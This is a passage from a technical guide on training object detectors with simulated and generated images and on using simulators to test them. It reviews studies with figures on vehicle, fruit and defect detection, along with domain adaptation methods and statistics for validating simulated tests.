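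When the randomisation ranges are too wide, the model scores poorly even on new synthetic images, and people also struggle to label them. Araya-Martinez and colleagues warn that unrestricted randomisation adds irrelevant images and dilutes the useful ones. It can even make a task impossible. Some of the parts in their study differ only in size, so a small steel ball close to the camera would look the same as a large one farther away. They kept the camera at realistic distances, and the detector named the right part in 41 of 51 photographs that each showed one such part. Random distances could cause the same problem for two vehicles of similar shape but different size.

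A detector trained only on simulated images may learn **cues that exist only in the simulator**, such as the sharp edge of a pasted truck or a repeated surface pattern. A likely sign is that it fails on real images even when their conditions are well inside the training ranges. To check, developers can render the same scenes in a second program. If the score drops sharply, the detector probably depended on quirks of the first program. Developers can also add other objects with the same sharp outlines, so that the outline no longer predicts a vehicle.

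A detector trained on images with unrealistically placed vehicles finds isolated vehicles but misses those in rows or behind others. When Tremblay and colleagues set their detector to find nearly every car, training on their randomised images led to more false alarms than training on Virtual KITTI. They suspect this was because their random layouts contained nothing like a row of parked cars.

*Structured Domain Randomization* (2018) places simulated objects in a plausible context. On KITTI, training on these images worked better than training on other synthetic images or on real images from a different setting. However, a detector can learn to rely too much on context. If every simulated truck is on a road, the detector may miss one in a field, so some of the training images should show objects in unusual places.

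When the 3D models vary in quality, the detector assigns too many vehicles to the classes with the most detailed models, as in the TNO study. A table of true against predicted classes shows this quickly.

### A sensible order for widening the ranges

If developers widen every range at once, they can't tell which change helped. The following order starts with the factors that are easiest to measure, then broadly follows the size of the effects in these studies.

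1. Match the real camera, distances and object sizes, and make objects rest on the ground. For vehicles between 1 and 3 km away, the first set of images might cover 0.8 to 3.5 km.
2. Vary the direction, brightness and colour of the light.
3. Add other objects, including some that partly hide the target, and vary the backgrounds.
4. Vary the surfaces of the target, except for markings that distinguish one class from another.
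5. Add weather, blur and noise across the operating envelope and slightly beyond it.

After each step, developers should retrain the model and score it on the real validation images. If a wider range lowers the score, they should go back to the previous range. Small differences may be due to chance. In the TNO study of 3D models, one detector's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over six runs with the same settings, so a one-point gain in a single run is weak evidence that the change helped.

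Rendering more images of the same kind soon stops helping much. Tremblay and colleagues saw little improvement beyond about 10,000 images with a pretrained network. In the SynthRender tests, the last increase, to 3,200 training images, raised mAP50 by only 0.2 points. Tobin and colleagues found that 1,000 images, each with a different set of textures, worked about as well as 10,000 images that shared 1,000 sets. Once the score levels off, a new source of variation is likely to help more than more images.

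Developers should also test whether to retrain the whole network. Some earlier researchers had recommended freezing the early layers after pretraining on real photographs, so that training on synthetic images couldn't make them worse. When Tremblay and colleagues tried this, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 78.1 to 66.4. They suspect their images were varied enough for the early layers to benefit from further training.

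## Adding a few real images to simulated ones

Developers who train only on simulated images still need some real ones for testing, so they can often collect a few more for training. Even a handful can help. When Araya-Martinez and colleagues added real photographs to their 4,000 simulated images of factory parts, one photograph raised mAP50 from 95.1 to 97.1, five raised it to 98.5 and ten to 98.8. With real photographs, the choice of simulated materials also mattered less. Random materials beat hand-made ones by 2.6 points without real photographs and by 0.1 with ten.

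### A test with 15 military vehicles

In the TNO study that fine-tuned the image generator FLUX for each of 15 military vehicles, Fokkinga and colleagues also measured how much the generated images help a detector. They collected 959 real photographs from the web, showing vehicles such as the Leopard tank, the Boxer armoured carrier and a DAF truck. They kept 449 for testing and 150 for choosing the best version of each trained detector.

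The detector was RF-DETR, a transformer with a pretrained DINOv2 backbone. The researchers trained it on 8 or 24 real photographs of each vehicle, on synthetic images, or on both. The synthetic images were of three kinds, with 150 of each per vehicle: renders of 3D models, images FLUX generated from text alone, and images FLUX generated from text and the edges of a render. The table gives the average mAP50 over three runs.

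| Training images | 8 real photographs per vehicle | 24 real photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered only (no real photographs) | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated from text | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and generated from edges | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, rendered and generated from edges | 82.7 | 89.3 |

A detector trained only on rendered images did badly, but adding rendered images to 8 photographs of each vehicle raised the score by 14.9 points. Adding the edge-guided images as well brought it to 82.7, almost the same as with 24 photographs of each vehicle and no synthetic images. The synthetic images therefore raised the score about as much as 16 more photographs of each vehicle, or 240 in all. With 24 photographs of each vehicle, the same synthetic images added only 6.2 points.

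Most of the benefit came from the renders. Adding edge-guided images to them gained another 4.9 points with 8 photographs but 1.4 with 24, and scores for renders and edge-guided images with 24 photographs had a standard deviation of 1.5 between runs. Both kinds of image require 3D models. Developers without them can still generate images from text, which gained 8.0 points with 8 photographs and 2.8 with 24.

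The low-data case also relied on 10 further labelled photographs per vehicle, which the researchers used to choose the best version of each detector. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because most of the photographs show a vehicle close up. Scores at stricter overlap thresholds were only 2.4 to 6.6 points below mAP50. Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that the detectors already placed their boxes well and that the extra training images mainly helped them classify the vehicle.

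The study didn't test whether a detector can find vehicles a few dozen pixels wide, often through haze, as long-range surveillance requires. The edge drawings covered only the vehicle, so the vehicle can look sharper than its surroundings. This caused no visible problems with large vehicles, but the researchers warn that it might with small or distant ones.

### Mixing, balancing and training in stages

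The simplest way to combine the images is to put them all in one training set. With 120 real photographs and 4,500 synthetic images, though, only 2.6% of the set would be real. Fokkinga and colleagues balanced their sets by repeating images until each source supplied about the same number. In the example, each real photograph would then appear about 19 times as often as each rendered image. A detector can memorise images repeated this often, so developers should alter the copies with ordinary augmentation.

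Balancing may also explain why studies recommend such different ratios. *A Synthetic Dataset for Manometry Recognition in Robotic Applications* (2025) found that equal numbers of real and synthetic images worked best for detecting pressure gauges, while three synthetic images per real one did no better than real images alone. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), a weld inspection model did best with 60 to 80 real images per 100 synthetic ones. The largest TNO sets had over 37 different synthetic images per real photograph, but balancing reduced the ratio during training to about two to one. Developers should probably adjust how often the model trains on each source before discarding synthetic images.

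Another approach is to train on synthetic images first and then fine-tune on real ones. Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning (2025), in *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*, compared this with training on both kinds together. They trained 1,800 image classifiers, covering 81 combinations of dataset, network and share of synthetic images. Fine-tuning gave the higher average accuracy in 69 of the 81 combinations, and its lead was usually largest when real images were scarce. With 90% synthetic images, one transformer was about twice as accurate after fine-tuning as after mixed training.

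The main exception was a convolutional network trained on black-and-white sketches as its "synthetic" images. Wachter and colleagues suspect that the sketches turned its early layers into crude edge detectors, which fine-tuning couldn't correct. All their networks were simple and started without pretraining, so the choice may matter less for a pretrained detector.

Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025), in *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, used a pretrained detector, Faster R-CNN, to find warehouse pallets. They trained it on up to 160 real and 500 rendered images and repeated each test ten times. Training on the two kinds of image in separate stages usually worked better than mixing them, but the gains were modest and sometimes no larger than the variation between runs. Partly realistic rendered scenes helped most with familiar pallets, while highly random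 ones helped most with pallets in unusual colours and positions. Each of the two test sets had only 20 images, so these differences are tentative.

A reasonable plan is to train on a balanced mix of simulated and real images, then fine-tune briefly on the real ones at a low learning rate. Developers should keep the fine-tuned version only if it does better on real validation images, including degraded ones, because fine-tuning on a small set can make a model less robust.

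### When synthetic images add little

In *SynSur*, Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026) generated images of pits in steel machine parts and replaced a growing share of the real training images with them. The table gives the mAP of two detectors on real images, averaged over three runs.

| Real images | Synthetic images | YOLOv26 | LW-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 65.2 | 66.6 |
| 75% | 25% | 65.5 | 65.6 |
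| 50% | 50% | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| 25% | 75% | 60.2 | 61.1 |
| 0% | 100% | 39.3 | 45.6 |

Replacing a quarter of the real images with synthetic ones made little difference, but replacing three quarters lowered scores by at least five points. Keeping all the real images and adding the same number of synthetic ones raised YOLOv26's score only from 65.2 to 66.7. LW-DETR never exceeded the mAP it reached with real images alone, although its mAP50 rose from 92.4 to 95.1, which suggests that it found more of the pits but placed its boxes less exactly.

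*Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (Hutter-Mironovova, 2026) reported even smaller gains. Its detectors were trained on photographs of plastic fruit, renders from Isaac Sim, or both. One test set showed plastic fruit against the same background, and the other showed real fruit against a new one. The table gives mAP50.

| Training images | Plastic fruit, same background | Real fruit, new background |
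|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| 5,000 synthetic | 65.6 | 51.0 |
| 50 real | 97.8 | 74.8 |
| 50 real, 1,000 synthetic | 97.4 | 74.7 |
| 50 real, 5,000 synthetic | 97.5 | 73.7 |
| 100 real | 98.3 | 70.3 |
| 100 real, 1,000 synthetic | 98.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 real, 5,000 synthetic | 98.4 | 68.0 |

Training on 50 photographs alone left almost no room for improvement on plastic fruit. There was plenty of room on real fruit, but only one of the four combinations of real and synthetic images beat the same photographs alone. Hutter-Mironovova concludes that combining the two sources improves robustness. The combinations did improve on synthetic images alone, but mostly not on real images alone. The paper reports no repeated runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. A newer detector, YOLO26s, scored 80.4 on real fruit after training on the same 50 photographs, a gain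 of 5.6 points, which is more than adding any of the synthetic images achieved.

Synthetic images seem to help most when real ones are very scarce and the simulator supplies something they lack. The TNO renders showed each vehicle from more angles than eight photographs could cover. The fruit renders varied the light and the position of the fruit, but apparently not in ways that made real fruit easier to recognise.

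### Using real images that have no labels

When developers have hours of real footage but nobody to label it, they can use unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a model on that footage together with labelled synthetic images. Unlike test-time adaptation, it happens before deployment, so developers can test the finished model.

**Translating the synthetic images.** A translation network changes synthetic images to look more like the real ones, and the detector trains on the results with the original labels. In SimGAN, an early example that Araya-Martinez and colleagues describe, one network refines each image while another tries to tell refined images from real ones. The refining network minimises

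realism loss + λ × (difference between the refined and original images)

The realism loss is high when the other network classifies the image as fake, and λ sets how strongly to discourage changes. If λ is too low, the network may alter or move a vehicle so that its label is wrong, as the image-editing model did in TNO's thermal study. If λ is too high, the image still looks synthetic.

**Domain-adversarial training.** The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016, leaves the images alone and tries to make the network's internal features the same for both kinds. It has a feature extractor, a task network that predicts the labels, and a domain classifier that guesses whether an image is synthetic or real. Each training step works as follows:

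1. Pass some labelled synthetic images and some unlabelled real ones through the feature extractor.
2. Calculate the task loss on the synthetic images and the domain loss on all of them.
3. Adjust the task network to reduce the task loss.
4. Adjust the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss, so that it gets better at telling the two kinds apart.
5. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce (task loss − λ × domain loss), so that its features still serve the task but give the domain classifier less to go on.

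Suppose a small increase in one of the extractor's weights would raise the task loss by 0.3 and the domain loss by 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the combined loss changes by 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1, so training increases the weight. This slightly reduces accuracy on synthetic images but makes the extractor's features for real images more like those for synthetic ones.

The method can go wrong if the two sets have different contents. If half the synthetic images but only a tenth of the real ones contain a tank, the two sets of features can match only if the network gives some images without a tank features like those of images with one, or the reverse. Developers should keep the share of each vehicle roughly equal in both sets, as far as they can estimate it without labels.

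DANN works less well for detectors than for classifiers. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues, who found only limited gains in 2019 and attributed this to the background. A vehicle 34 pixels wide and 12 high covers about 0.02% of a 1,920 × 1,080 image. The domain classifier can distinguish simulated images from real ones by their grass and sky, so training mostly makes the features of the grass and sky similar across the two domains. Later methods also match the features inside each candidate box. That should help, but only if the detector proposes a box around the real vehicle.

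**Self-training on pseudo-labels.** A detector trained on synthetic images labels the real ones. Developers keep its confident detections as pseudo-labels, train a new detector on these and the synthetic images, and may repeat the process.

The confidence threshold is hard to set. Suppose the footage contains 1,000 trucks. At a threshold of 0.9, the detector might label 400 of them correctly and add 10 false boxes. The other 600 trucks then count as background, so the next detector learns to ignore trucks like them. At 0.5, it might label 700 correctly but add 200 false boxes. A common compromise is to use the boxes above 0.9 as labels and exclude regions that scored between 0.5 and 0.9 from the loss. This doesn't help with trucks the detector missed completely, which are often faint or partly hidden.

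Labelling a few images by hand is usually a better start. If drawing and checking a box takes a minute, 120 boxes take two hours. The pseudo-labels can then serve as drafts for people to correct.

### Why a few real images help so much

Hofmeijer and colleagues call this an open question. One possible explanation is that real images teach the detector to rely less on cues that exist only in the simulator, such as an unnaturally sharp outline. Real trucks lack that outline, so a detector that relies on it would make large errors on them, and training to reduce those errors would shift it towards cues that work in both kinds of image. A few dozen examples may be enough if the detector has already learned those other cues and only has to rely on them more.

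There is some evidence that most of the needed change is in a detector's later layers. Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023), in *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, trained YOLOv3 detectors on real driving images or on scenes from *Grand Theft Auto V*. They then ran the same 200 real images through both and compared each layer's outputs with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

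CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two networks' outputs at one layer, with each column's average subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way, even if one set of outputs is a rotated or rescaled version of the other, and 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

The similarity was above 0.9 in the first 13 layers, but only 0.05 to 0.2 in the layers that output the boxes. If the early layers already extract useful edges and shapes from real images, a few real examples could correct how the later layers combine them. The detectors' scores fit this explanation. On real images, the game-trained detector had an mAP50 of 12, compared with 43 for the one trained on real images. Freezing the backbone during training on game images made no difference, so damage to the pretrained layers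 did not cause the low score.

The evidence is thin, however. All the detectors started from the same pretrained backbone, which would make their early layers similar. The study compared one real dataset with one synthetic one, and detectors trained on two real datasets might also differ mostly in their later layers. The researchers also shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels, far smaller than the detectors' training images, to fit the calculation into memory.

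The sketch experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that early layers can be the problem when a network has no pretraining. Developers can check their own detector by fine-tuning only its later layers on the real images and comparing its scores with those of a fully fine-tuned version. If the scores are about equal, the early layers probably needed little correction.

Real images may also teach a detector how people draw the boxes. In the SynthRender experiment, ten photographs raised mAP50 by 3.7 points and the stricter COCO-style mAP by 6.8. Much of the improvement was therefore in box placement. Some of the gain may also have come from learning the particular room and camera.

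### More photographs or more simulation?

Extra synthetic images take little time to make once the system is running. Bay and colleagues rendered 500 warehouse scenes in about two hours on one graphics card, and Kühn and colleagues needed about eight hours on one card for 420 finished defect images. Pasting is much faster. In *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection*, Agarwal, Guo and colleagues (2025) made about 25 pasted images per second, roughly ten times the rate of their rendering and diffusion methods. Most of the effort goes into the 3D models, the set-up and the checking, and it hardly depends on the number of images.

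The TNO result allows a rough price comparison. With 8 photographs per vehicle, adding the synthetic images helped about as much as adding 16 more photographs. Suppose a good 3D model and its checks cost €1,500 per vehicle. If suitable photographs are on the web and cost €20 each to find and label, 16 of them cost €320, which is cheaper than simulation. If each photograph requires a share of a field trial and costs €200, 16 of them cost €3,200 and simulation is cheaper. With 24 photographs per vehicle, the synthetic images helped less, so the case for simulation is weaker unless it covers conditions that the photographs lack.

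Developers can measure the trade-off on their own problem by training on half the real images and on all of them, each with and without the synthetic images. Suppose half the real images give an mAP of 50, all of them give 60, and half plus the synthetic images give 53. Doubling the real images added 10 points and adding the synthetic ones added 3, so collecting more real images looks like the better use of effort. If all the real images plus the synthetic ones also give about 60, more synthetic images of the same kind are unlikely to help. Each of the four runs needs repeating a few times, since the TNO scores with 8 photographs per vehicle had a standard deviation of 3 points.

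Once the validation and test sets are large enough, new photographs should add places, cameras and weather, because ten photographs from ten new sites can be more useful than a hundred near-copies. In the fruit study, going from 50 to 100 photographs of plastic fruit against the same background lowered the score on real fruit from 74.8 to 70.3.

The remaining errors on real validation images also indicate which images to add. If the detector confuses two similar vehicles, close photographs of both are likely to help more than extra renders of crude 3D models. If it misses vehicles seen from above or half hidden by trees, a simulator can supply hundreds of such views in an afternoon. For fog and darkness, developers may need both simulated images to cover the full range of severity and a few real ones to correct the simulator's errors.

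## Using simulation as a test

A simulator that is good for training may be poor for testing. Unrealistic images can be useful for training, as domain randomisation shows, but a detector has to succeed and fail on simulated test images as it would on real ones.

Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Evaluating a GAN for enhancing camera simulation for robotics*, evaluated the same images both as training data and as test data. They compared street scenes from *Grand Theft Auto V* with versions that a neural network had altered to look like Cityscapes photographs. The altered images were clearly better for training and cut a segmentation network's sim-to-real gap to about a third.

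When used for testing, the altered images predicted real performance 20 to 30% better than the plain game images did for a network that the researchers had trained on Cityscapes themselves. The plain game images were better at predicting the real performance of a ready-made Cityscapes network. The researchers suspect that the ready-made network's more varied training had already made it less sensitive to changes of style.

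### Three claims a simulated test can support

The table lists three claims, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The test finds failures | The detector misses trucks in low sun | Real images that confirm some of the failures |
| It ranks models correctly | Detector A is better than detector B in haze | Real scores for several models, in the same order |
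| It gives the right failure rate | The detector misses 4% of trucks | Matching real and simulated rates, and the right mix of conditions |

A simulator's results can support some claims about a model but not others. If the simulator lowers every model's score by 20 points, it still ranks the models correctly but gives the wrong failure rate. A simulator that ranks two similar models in the wrong order may still show that both miss trucks in low sun.

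### Changing one condition at a time

The main advantage of simulated tests is control. A tester can render the same 500 scenes with the sun at several heights and keep the vehicles, camera and noise the same. Any change in the score then comes from the sun's height. Hofmeijer and colleagues recommend this kind of testing, but note that researchers have studied synthetic images much less for testing than for training.

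However, the explanation holds only inside the simulator. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a road junction in Eindhoven in the Unity game engine and compared detection results in the simulation with results on real video. The table shows the average precision at 25% overlap for the larger of their two YOLOv8 detectors.

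| Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 79 | 73 |
| Day, rain | 79 | 72 |
| Night, dry | 76 | 56 |
| Night, rain | 61 | 59 |

In the real video, darkness alone lowered the score by 3 points and rain alone had no effect, but the two together lowered it by 18. In the simulation, darkness alone lowered the score by 17 points, and adding rain did not lower it further. A developer who saw only the simulated scores would try to improve performance on dry nights, when the real problem was rain at night. The close match on rainy nights (61 and 59) looks like a coincidence, since darkness alone accounted for the drop in the simulation.

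The figures for real footage are rough because each comes from 60 frames of one 15-minute video. The comparison would also have been cleaner if the simulated scenes had reused the same vehicle positions in every condition.

### Searching for rare and dangerous cases

Random scenes are a slow way to find rare failures. If a detector fails in one scene out of 10,000, a tester has to render an average of 10,000 scenes to see one failure. A directed search starts with a few hundred random scenes, picks those in which the detector was least confident about a vehicle that was present, and makes small changes to them. It repeats this with the lowest-confidence new scenes until the detector fails.

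Each step of a simulated test requires rendering a scene and running the detector, which takes a lot of computing time over millions of scenes. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) replaces both with a small network. From inputs such as an object's position, its size and the share of it that is hidden, the network predicts whether the detector would find the object and where the detector would place it. In the CARLA simulator, this cut computing time by a factor of 20. In one test case, a car swerves out of the lane and reveals a parked car in front of the vehicle under test.

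Their network covers only objects that are actually present, so it can't predict false detections. A search that uses it will miss cases in which a vehicle brakes for an object that isn't there. Testers should also rerun the worst scenes with the full simulator and detector, because the small network only approximates them.

A directed search oversamples hard conditions, so its failure rate does not measure how often failures happen in use. Testers can correct for this if they know how often each condition occurs. Suppose half the simulated scenes have dense fog, and the detector fails in 40% of those and 1% of the others. The raw failure rate is 20.5%. If only 1% of real scenes have dense fog, the weighted rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.4%. The weights have to come from real data, such as weather records.

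### Real weakness or rendering fault?

Some failures in simulation are caused by the test rather than the detector. Fokkinga and colleagues also compared real KITTI scenes with their copies in a newer version of Virtual KITTI. In a crowded street, the larger detector missed 32% of the labelled vehicles in the copy but only 12% in the real video. Many of the extra misses were vehicles so well hidden that even a person could hardly see them. The simulator had labelled these vehicles automatically, while human annotators had left such vehicles out.

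The labels could also make the real results look worse. On a forest road, the real video and the copy had the same number of labels, but the detector had 1,022 false positives on the real video and 267 on the copy. Many of the real objects were missing from the copy. In other frames, the detections counted as false positives were real cars that nobody had labelled. The simulated camera also seemed to point slightly higher than the real one.

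A few checks separate most faults from real weaknesses:

1. Look at the image and its label. The object should be visible, correctly labelled and resting on the ground.
2. Render the same scene in easy conditions. If the detector still misses the truck in clear daylight, the 3D model is a likelier cause than the fog.
3. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed or the renderer. A failure that disappears probably came from one of them.
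4. Look for the same failure in real images, or stage the scene in the field.

The last check, whether the detector makes the same mistakes on real and simulated images, is the most convincing. In the Eindhoven study, the detector sometimes misclassified vehicles in the top corners of the picture as aeroplanes. It did this on both real and simulated images, so the mistake clearly came from the detector and not the simulation.

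### Evidence on ranking models

The best-known test of ranking comes from robot navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned a room with cardboard obstacles into the Habitat simulator. They then ran nine navigation models on the same routes in the real and simulated rooms, with 405 runs in each. Their Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC) is the ordinary correlation between the models' simulated and real scores.

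The SRCC for success was only 0.18 with the settings of a 2019 public competition. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. One cause was that the virtual robot slid along any wall it hit, whereas the real robot stopped when it hit one. The models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding.

The researchers tried the simulator with and without sliding, each at 11 levels of movement noise, and kept the combination with the highest SRCC, which had no sliding and no noise. With these settings, the SRCC for success rose to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short routes, the SRCC rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

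These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tuned the settings on the same nine models and rooms. Even without that problem, a correlation of 0.844 from nine models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97. The best setting also had no movement noise, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues take this as a sign that their noise model was wrong. A safer procedure is to tune the simulator on some models and places, then measure the correlation on others.

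Newer results for drone images are mixed. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add debris to real drone pictures of roads. Four vision-language systems scored 0.08 to 0.21 lower in F1 on the 200 synthetic images than on 76 real ones, but their ranking stayed the same. Only the lead of the best system, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was large enough to rule out chance. The synthetic images also exaggerated some errors. One system, Rex-Omni, made about two false detections per real image and ten per synthetic image.

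Their other test used four detectors of people and vehicles. The table shows mAP on real images from VisDrone, a public drone dataset, and on synthetic images from a company's collection.

| Detector | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

Faster R-CNN ranked first on real images but last on synthetic ones. The real-image scores are so close that their order could be partly chance, and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for them. But a tester who saw only the synthetic scores would think RF-DETR was far better than Faster R-CNN, when it was slightly worse on real images.

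The synthetic pictures showed different scenes from those in VisDrone, including fires and water rescues, so the image generator may not have caused the reversal. Zhi and colleagues also compared the synthetic pictures with real ones of the same kinds of scene, and found that the synthetic ones had too few small objects. In three of the five kinds of scene, about 1% or less of the synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones. They don't claim that this shortage caused the reversal.

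None of these studies shows that fully simulated scenes predict real results better than corrupted photographs do. Agnihotri and colleagues' correlation of 0.76 for corrupted street scenes can't be compared with Kadian and colleagues' figures for navigation. A fair comparison would run both kinds of test on the same models and check the results against the same real images. Until someone does that, corrupted photographs are the simpler choice for testing blur, noise and compression, because their scenes and objects are already real. Simulation is more useful for viewpoints, vehicles and layouts that no photograph shows.

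### Comparing a network's response to real and simulated images

A simulated image can differ from a photograph in every pixel and still be a good test, if the detector responds to both in the same way. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, based a method on this idea that doesn't need matching pairs of images. They tried it on small red and green cones in a laboratory and a hallway, and in simulated versions of both places.

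For each cone, the method collects real and simulated cones of similar size and position relative to their neighbours. It then compares the two groups' IoU scores, which measure how well the detector's boxes fit, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average amount by which the scores in one group would have to change to match those in the other. If the IoUs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in one group and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the other, the distance is 0.1. The method also reports the share of real cones that have a simulated counterpart, because a small distance means little if only a tenth of them do.

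In the laboratory, a detector trained on real images responded almost identically to real and simulated cones, while one trained on simulated images responded quite differently to the two. The simulator was therefore a good test of the first detector but a poor test of the second, even though both received the same images.

The scores of the detector trained in simulation also differed more between the real laboratory and the real hallway than between the two simulated places, which surprised the researchers. Testers should therefore measure the difference between real sites before judging a gap between simulated and real results. If a detector's scores differ by 10 points between two real sites, a 10-point difference between a simulated site and a real one isn't evidence of a bad simulator. The cones were a simple case, and the simulated images had no noise or blur, so the study doesn't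 show how well the camera model would work on degraded images.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With no failures in 100 trials, the failure rate could still be 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

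The trials have to be independent. Suppose 3,000 frames come from 100 drives of 30 frames each, and results within a drive have a correlation of 0.3. The frames are then equivalent to only about 309 independent images, by the formula for effective numbers in the section on real test sets, so the bound is about 1%. Simulation has the same problem. A program can render 3,000 scenes overnight, but if they all contain the same two truck models, the test gives little evidence of performance on other trucks.

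A simulator makes it easy to run many trials, but the bound then applies to the simulated failure rate. Suppose a detector passes 3,000 simulated scenes, which gives a bound of 0.1%, but the simulator leaves out wet snow on the lens. If wet snow is present 2% of the time in real use and the detector fails in 10% of those cases, this adds 0.2 percentage points to the real failure rate, twice the bound. More simulated trials would not reveal the problem, because the simulator would still leave out the snow.

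### Combining a few real tests with many simulated ones

Simulation can still make a small real test more precise. The usual tool is a control variate, a cheap measurement that rises and falls with the expensive one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and self-driving cars. A tester scores the model on n real scenes, on simulated copies of those scenes, and on k further simulated scenes. The estimate is

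real average − β × (simulated average on the copies − simulated average on the further scenes)

where β depends on how closely the real and simulated scores move together. Suppose a detector finds 70% of trucks in the real images, 75% in their copies and 72% in the further scenes, and β is 0.8. The copies were easier than the further scenes, so the real images were probably a little easy too. The estimate is 70 − 0.8 × 3, or 67.6%.

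With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of one real score / n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated scores of the same scene. When k is very large, the last factor is simply 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.36, so 200 real images do the work of 200/0.36, or about 556. The table gives the equivalent number of real images for other cases.

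| Correlation | 200 real images, 2,000 further simulated ones | 200 real images, unlimited simulated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 218 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 297 | 313 |
| 0.8 | 478 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 759 | 1,053 |

Unlike the SRCC, which compares different models, ρ compares different scenes for one model. A simulator could rank nine detectors perfectly and still fail to predict which trucks any of them will miss.

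The variance of the estimate falls more when simulated and real scores are more closely correlated. Using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, Luo and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 and reduced the variance by up to 82.9%. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by only 0.3%. They then trained a small network to predict the real score from the simulated score and the robot's commands, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance still fell by only 6%, because the 50 real trials used for training couldn't also count towards the estimate.

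Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used a related method called prediction-powered inference to test robot arms. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by a little over 25% at a correlation of 0.72, by about 20% at 0.59 and not at all at −0.05. The formula above gives a reduction of about half at 0.72. The difference is probably due in part to their confidence intervals, which are wider because they are guaranteed to hold even with few trials.

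Averaging each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions also raised the correlation, without any extra real trials. This should help with detectors too, because a tiny shift of the camera can make a detector miss an object it would otherwise find. In the cone study, turning the simulated camera by about one degree and moving it by about a centimetre noticeably changed the scores of individual cones.

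The combined estimate is valid only under certain conditions:

- The real scenes must be a random sample of the conditions that the claim covers, and the further simulated scenes must come from the same mix. Luo and colleagues warn that real test data often favour interesting or dangerous cases.
- Each real scene needs its own simulated copy, and the model and its settings must be the same in both.
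- Scenes must be independent, so several frames from one drive should count as one scene.
- Testers must measure the correlation on their own pairs. Using the same pairs to choose β adds a small bias, which separate pairs would avoid.
- The score must be an average over scenes, such as the share of trucks found. mAP isn't, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

Badithela and colleagues warn that when there are only a few pairs, the variance estimate behind the usual control-variate interval can be too low. In a trial with one simulator standing in for reality, the interval contained the true value less often as they added simulated runs. Ordinary intervals also assume that the tester chose the number of trials beforehand, so they are too optimistic if the tester stops as soon as the result looks good. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators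 with intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops, but demonstrates the method only on made-up data.

The method doesn't help when testing for very rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 200 real images contain 0.2 failures on average, so there are usually none from which to measure the correlation.

### What a simulation credibility file should contain

Anyone who relies on a simulated result needs to know which claims the simulator can support and what the evidence is for each. A credibility file records both in one place. The entries below are invented examples for a truck detector.

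| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ranks detectors for trucks 30 to 100 pixels wide, in daylight haze |
| Limits | Not for night, rain or failure rates |
| Versions | Simulator, 3D models, camera settings and random seeds |
| Known omissions | No dirt on the lens, no drifting fog, only six truck models |
| Label rules | Boxes cover visible parts only, and trucks over 80% hidden count as "ignore" |
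| Camera check | Noise and sharpness measured on the real camera, with the date |
| Comparison with real images | Scores for eight detectors at four sites, by condition, with intervals |
| Difference between real sites | 6 points on average |
| Correlation by scene | 0.55 over 150 pairs |
| Coverage | 70% of real trucks have a simulated counterpart of similar size and surroundings |
| Faults found | Wheels sank into soft ground until version 1.3 |
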